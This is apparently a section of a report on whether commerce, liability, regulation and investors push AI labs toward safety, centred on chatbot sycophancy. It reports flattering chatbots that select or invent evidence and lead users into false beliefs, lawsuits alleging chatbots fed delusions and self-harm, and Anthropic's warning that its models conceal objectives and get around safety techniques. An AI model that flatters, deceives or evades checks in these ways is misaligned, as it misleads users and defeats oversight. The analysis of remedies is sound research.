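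| Protection from rare catastrophes | A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Potentially everyone | Not until it happens |

A harm that falls on people who are neither the buyer nor the seller is an *externality*. Almost all the harm from the scam email is an externality, and so is most of the damage from a biological weapon. Flattery is a different problem because it mainly harms the user, who can't see the harm.

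A simple formula shows how much each problem matters:

what buyers will pay = share of the harm that falls on them × share of that harm they notice × harm prevented

As an invented example, suppose safeguards against bad code, flattery and scam emails each cost a company $2 per user per year, in testing and lost renewals, and each prevent $10 of harm. A business that buys a coding agent bears all the harm from bad code and notices 90% of it, so it will pay up to $9 for the safeguard. Users of a flattering chatbot bear all the harm but notice only 10% of it, so they will pay up to $1. Someone who orders a scam email notices the harm but bears perhaps 5% of it, so they will pay up to 50 cents. The company would add only the safeguard for code, even though each of the three prevents harm worth five times its cost.

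Buyers seem to reward data protection. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's plan to go public, Mowshowitz (2026) lists data retention problems with the Fable model among the reasons Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. He also mentions unpopular models and a strong new competitor from OpenAI, so the size of the effect is unclear.

### Flattery that a careful user can't detect

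We might expect users who know that chatbots flatter to notice more than 10% of the harm. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who reason perfectly from the evidence they believe they have, to test how much this knowledge helps.

In the simulation, the user is unsure whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

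1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports it accurately, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and invents it if necessary.
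4. The user updates her belief by the rules of probability.

The parameter π sets how often the chatbot is sycophantic instead of impartial. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for leading models.

With each report, a user who trusts the chatbot multiplies her odds in favor of whatever the report supports by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. If she starts undecided, she becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it, because 1.5¹² is about 130. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this happening is (0.4 / 0.6)¹², or about 0.8%, however long they talk.

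Even if it never says anything false, a sycophantic chatbot makes a user far more likely to become confident in a falsehood. When the user voices the false view, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), and the sycophantic chatbot will report that piece. An impartial chatbot would report support for the false view only 40% of the time. Once the user is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, she is more likely to hear facts for it than against it. Three misleading facts in a row at the start are enough to make her that sure.

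The table gives the chance that a trusting user eventually becomes 99% sure of the falsehood, calculated from Chandra and colleagues' settings. The chances in their own simulations are somewhat lower because those simulations stopped at 100 rounds.

| Chatbot | Sycophantic in half of rounds | Sycophantic in every round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports only true facts, but selects them | 6% | 15% |
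| Invents evidence when it needs to | 31% | 50% |

Chandra and colleagues then simulated users who knew that the chatbot might flatter them and estimated how often it did so as they talked. These users became convinced of the falsehood much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of responses were sycophantic. At 60% and above, the rate fell because users recognized the flattery and stopped trusting the chatbot. The chatbot that only selected true facts misled these users more often than the one that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection leaves fewer signs for a user to detect.

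The simulated user has nobody else to ask and starts with no opinion, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real people will be misled. A friend or a doctor could interrupt the spiral, and a user who begins fairly sure of the truth is harder to mislead. But the result undermines the idea that only careless users are at risk. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who continued to spiral even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

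If real users behave at all like the simulated ones, customers would leave a chatbot that always agrees but might stay with one that agrees half the time. Labs also have good commercial reasons to stop their models from inventing facts, since businesses pay for accuracy. Fewer invented facts would protect users overall, but could make the remaining flattery harder to recognize.

### Whether commerce favors alignment

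Some people expect the market to reward safe AI. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, argued this at a WIRED event in December 2025, comparing Anthropic's reports on its models' failures to a carmaker's release of crash tests. On this view, a model that ignores its user is a bad product. An agent that deletes files against instructions is no use to a business, however capable it is, so a lab that wants to sell agents has to learn to make them obey.

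InstructGPT, which was trained to do what people asked, provided early support for this argument. Raters preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

The usual reply is that pleasing a user differs from serving the user's interests, and that both differ from serving the public. Cheng, Lee and colleagues made the first point when they concluded that developers lack incentives to curb sycophancy. Bhaskar Chakravorti makes a version of the second in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), where he complains that Anthropic has told investors a great deal about the risks to them and told the public little about the risks to everyone else.

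Amodei's comparison with cars illustrates both what the market rewards in safety and what it leaves out. Crash tests help buyers choose cars that protect the people inside, and carmakers compete on the results. Buyers have much less reason to pay for a softer hood that protects pedestrians. By analogy, the market should reward developers for making AI reliable and obedient, but give them much less reason to stop it from helping with scams or weapons. Flattery would be like a fault that injures passengers without their knowing it.

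There is little direct evidence that businesses choose AI suppliers on safety. Anthropic presents itself as safety-focused and has overtaken OpenAI in revenue, but its coding tools are enough to explain that. A good experiment would offer businesses two equally capable models and measure how much more they would pay for the one that did better on independent safety tests. It would have to separate safety for the buyer from safety for others, because a bank may pay to keep its own data secure without caring whether the same model is safe for teenagers.

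The labs themselves may be the customers with the strongest interest in alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", so misaligned behavior could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into later models. Anthropic would bear much of this harm, and its staff are better able to look for misalignment than any other customer. But the company also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It warns that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result", so even an expert customer may not be able to tell how aligned a model is.

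### A customer who wanted fewer limits

Sometimes a buyer wants less protection for other people. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models. Anthropic objected in particular to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

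Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August, a federal district court largely agreed that the government had retaliated against the company in violation of the First Amendment. In September, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Nolan, the company warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

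This case comes closer to a conflict test than most of the evidence on flattery. Anthropic and a large customer took opposing public positions, and Anthropic kept its position for months at a known cost. This is good evidence that a lab will sometimes give up revenue to protect people who don't buy its products.

The case is limited evidence about training, because the dispute was over how customers may use the models. Anthropic's leaders may have made the decision without its researchers. The company may also have benefited, since some customers and job applicants probably admired the refusal. Other suppliers can sell the government what Anthropic won't, so the refusal may have protected the public less than it hurt the company.

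### Lawsuits

A successful lawsuit makes a company pay for harm that its customers didn't notice in time, or for harm to other people. OpenAI faces a growing number of lawsuits over ChatGPT. According to press reports cited by Chandra and colleagues, by late 2025 at least 14 deaths had been linked to severe delusional spirals with chatbots, and families had filed five wrongful-death suits against AI companies.

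Plaintiffs filed more in 2026, and their complaints describe different failures:

- In June, a mother alleged that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide (CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes the case).
- In July, a California man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.
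- In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.
- The same month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they accuse it of practicing medicine without a license.

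These allegations will be hard to prove, because people in distress may turn to a chatbot for reasons that would have put them in danger anyway. The epilepsy case could be important because, if the woman asked for the schedule, ChatGPT did what its user wanted, and the court would have to decide whether a company can be liable for a model that was too compliant.

Lawsuits give a company reason to prevent deaths and other severe harms that a family can document. They give it much less reason to protect someone who wastes a year on a bad business plan, since few people would sue over that or could show that the chatbot caused it. A company could also reduce its legal risk without making its model franker, by detecting users in crisis and treating only them differently.

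Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent a catastrophe when the damage would exceed what it can pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is $100 million a year. It would have no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Insurance could close part of the gap, but Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry may not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

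### Regulators

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, announced in September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. Ruberry (2026) noted in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the news came a day after technology leaders signed an accord at the White House to regulate themselves. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

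On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the demands to each company ran to 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

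Marketing materials may affect which behaviors companies train. A company that advertises honest or safe AI but trains something else might be deceiving its customers. That gives it a reason to make its models follow its published rules, but also a reason to publish vaguer ones. OpenAI separately faces subpoenas from 42 state attorneys general, which cover sycophancy and user retention more directly.

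California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. A company must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for handling talk of suicide. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The fixed sum helps when a real harm is hard to price. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, so it may apply to general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. A chatbot could comply with all of these rules while praising everything the user said, because the law doesn't forbid flattery.

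In December 2025, China's internet regulator went further, publishing draft rules on human-like AI for comment. The draft told providers not to make addiction, psychological control of users or the replacement of human contact a design goal, and to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. The draft is unusual in regulating the behavior that developers aim for. But a ban on design goals would miss a model that became addictive unintentionally, through selection for retention.

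### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

Investors can also reward or punish a lab for its safety commitments. Anthropic's filing for its first public share sale warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Securities law gives companies a reason to list every danger, because investors can sue over any they leave out. A long list therefore doesn't show that the company will spend money to prevent those dangers.

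The *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. The company must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects, and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders will hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Someone who buys shares therefore has little power to make Anthropic abandon a safety rule that costs money.

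That protects the founders' discretion but doesn't ensure that they use it for safety. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not a safety body. He also thinks the filing understates how much the company would sacrifice for safety. In his reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will take other steps to slow frontier AI development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its main safety policy, likewise has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

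Shareholders can still affect the company through the price they pay. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to value its shares less. At the $70 to $78 price range in the November amendment, Anthropic would raise $56 billion to $63 billion, so a 5% discount would cost it about $3 billion. That would be a rough market price for its promise to balance profit against other goals, though it would be hard to separate from investors' other reasons for paying less.

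Anthropic also faces financial pressure that the founders' votes can't remove. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company had $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter and $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing power, or about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic has to keep growing quickly to pay for these commitments, and a safety measure that delays a model by a few months could cost it billions of dollars.

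Chakravorti proposes a second prospectus describing the risks to the public, much as the railway manias led to the prospectus for investors. Investors use a prospectus to decide what to pay for shares, but the public isn't buying shares and can't respond that way. A public prospectus would therefore need readers with some power to act on it, such as regulators, insurers or large customers.

### How the remedies compare

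In the flattery example, the safeguard costs $2 per user per year and prevents $10 of harm, but users will pay only $1 for it. A remedy must therefore make adding the safeguard worth another $1 per user per year to the company, or lower its cost.

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Whether the company adds the safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One injured user in 20 wins full compensation | Saves the company $0.50 in damages | No, the total is $1.50 |
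| The same, with triple damages | Saves it $1.50 | Yes, the total is $2.50 |
| Users notice 25% of the harm instead of 10% | They will pay $2.50 | Yes |
| The board accepts up to $1.50 per user in lost profit for safety | Adds $1.50 | Yes, the total is $2.50 |
| A better sycophancy test lowers the cost of the safeguard to $0.80 | Users will still pay $1 | Yes |

Which of these would work outside the example depends on what sets the behavioral targets.

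If market demand determines which AI behaviors get trained, remedies have to change what a company earns. Liability helps where harms are severe and provable. Better information helps where users can act on it, though the simulation by Chandra and colleagues suggests that a general warning about flattery would leave some users vulnerable to it. Scores published by an independent tester would be easier for users to act on, because they could compare chatbots without having to detect flattery themselves.

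Prices can also change the incentive to prolong conversations. In the earlier example of an ad-supported chatbot, each message brought in 1.5 cents and cost one cent to answer. A tax of one-third on advertising income would remove all the profit from an extra message. But it would also make the free service unprofitable, so users who couldn't afford a subscription might lose access.

Appeals to researchers' conscience would achieve little in this case, since a rival lab could take the customers.

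If researchers and developers set the targets, the important questions are who they are and who can overrule them. Useful remedies would protect employees who object, give testers a binding veto (OpenAI has promised something similar), and let outside reviewers see what the training rewards. Disclosure would work partly because researchers care what their peers think. These measures would also give more power to a small, unelected group that may be wrong about what users need. Liability would matter less in that case, though it could still help developers who already wanted a safer model persuade their managers.

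If measurements set the targets, a lab may train flattery without knowing it, and neither fines nor good intentions will help until someone finds the cause. The remedy is a better test, such as showing the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and comparing the scores. If the plan gets 8 out of 10 as the user's and 6 as a stranger's, the two-point difference measures flattery, and the lab could subtract it from the reward. The lab can do this without agreeing on how good the plan is. Labs would also need to test for omissions, because a check on whether each statement is true would pass a chatbot that misleads people by selecting facts.

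Heavier liability may lead cautious lawyers to advise labs against testing for sycophancy, because the tests create records that a plaintiff or an attorney general can demand. If measurements are the main cause of flattery, skipping the tests would remove the best chance of fixing it. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring every large lab to run the tests and publish the results, or by reducing damages for labs that tested and acted on what they found.
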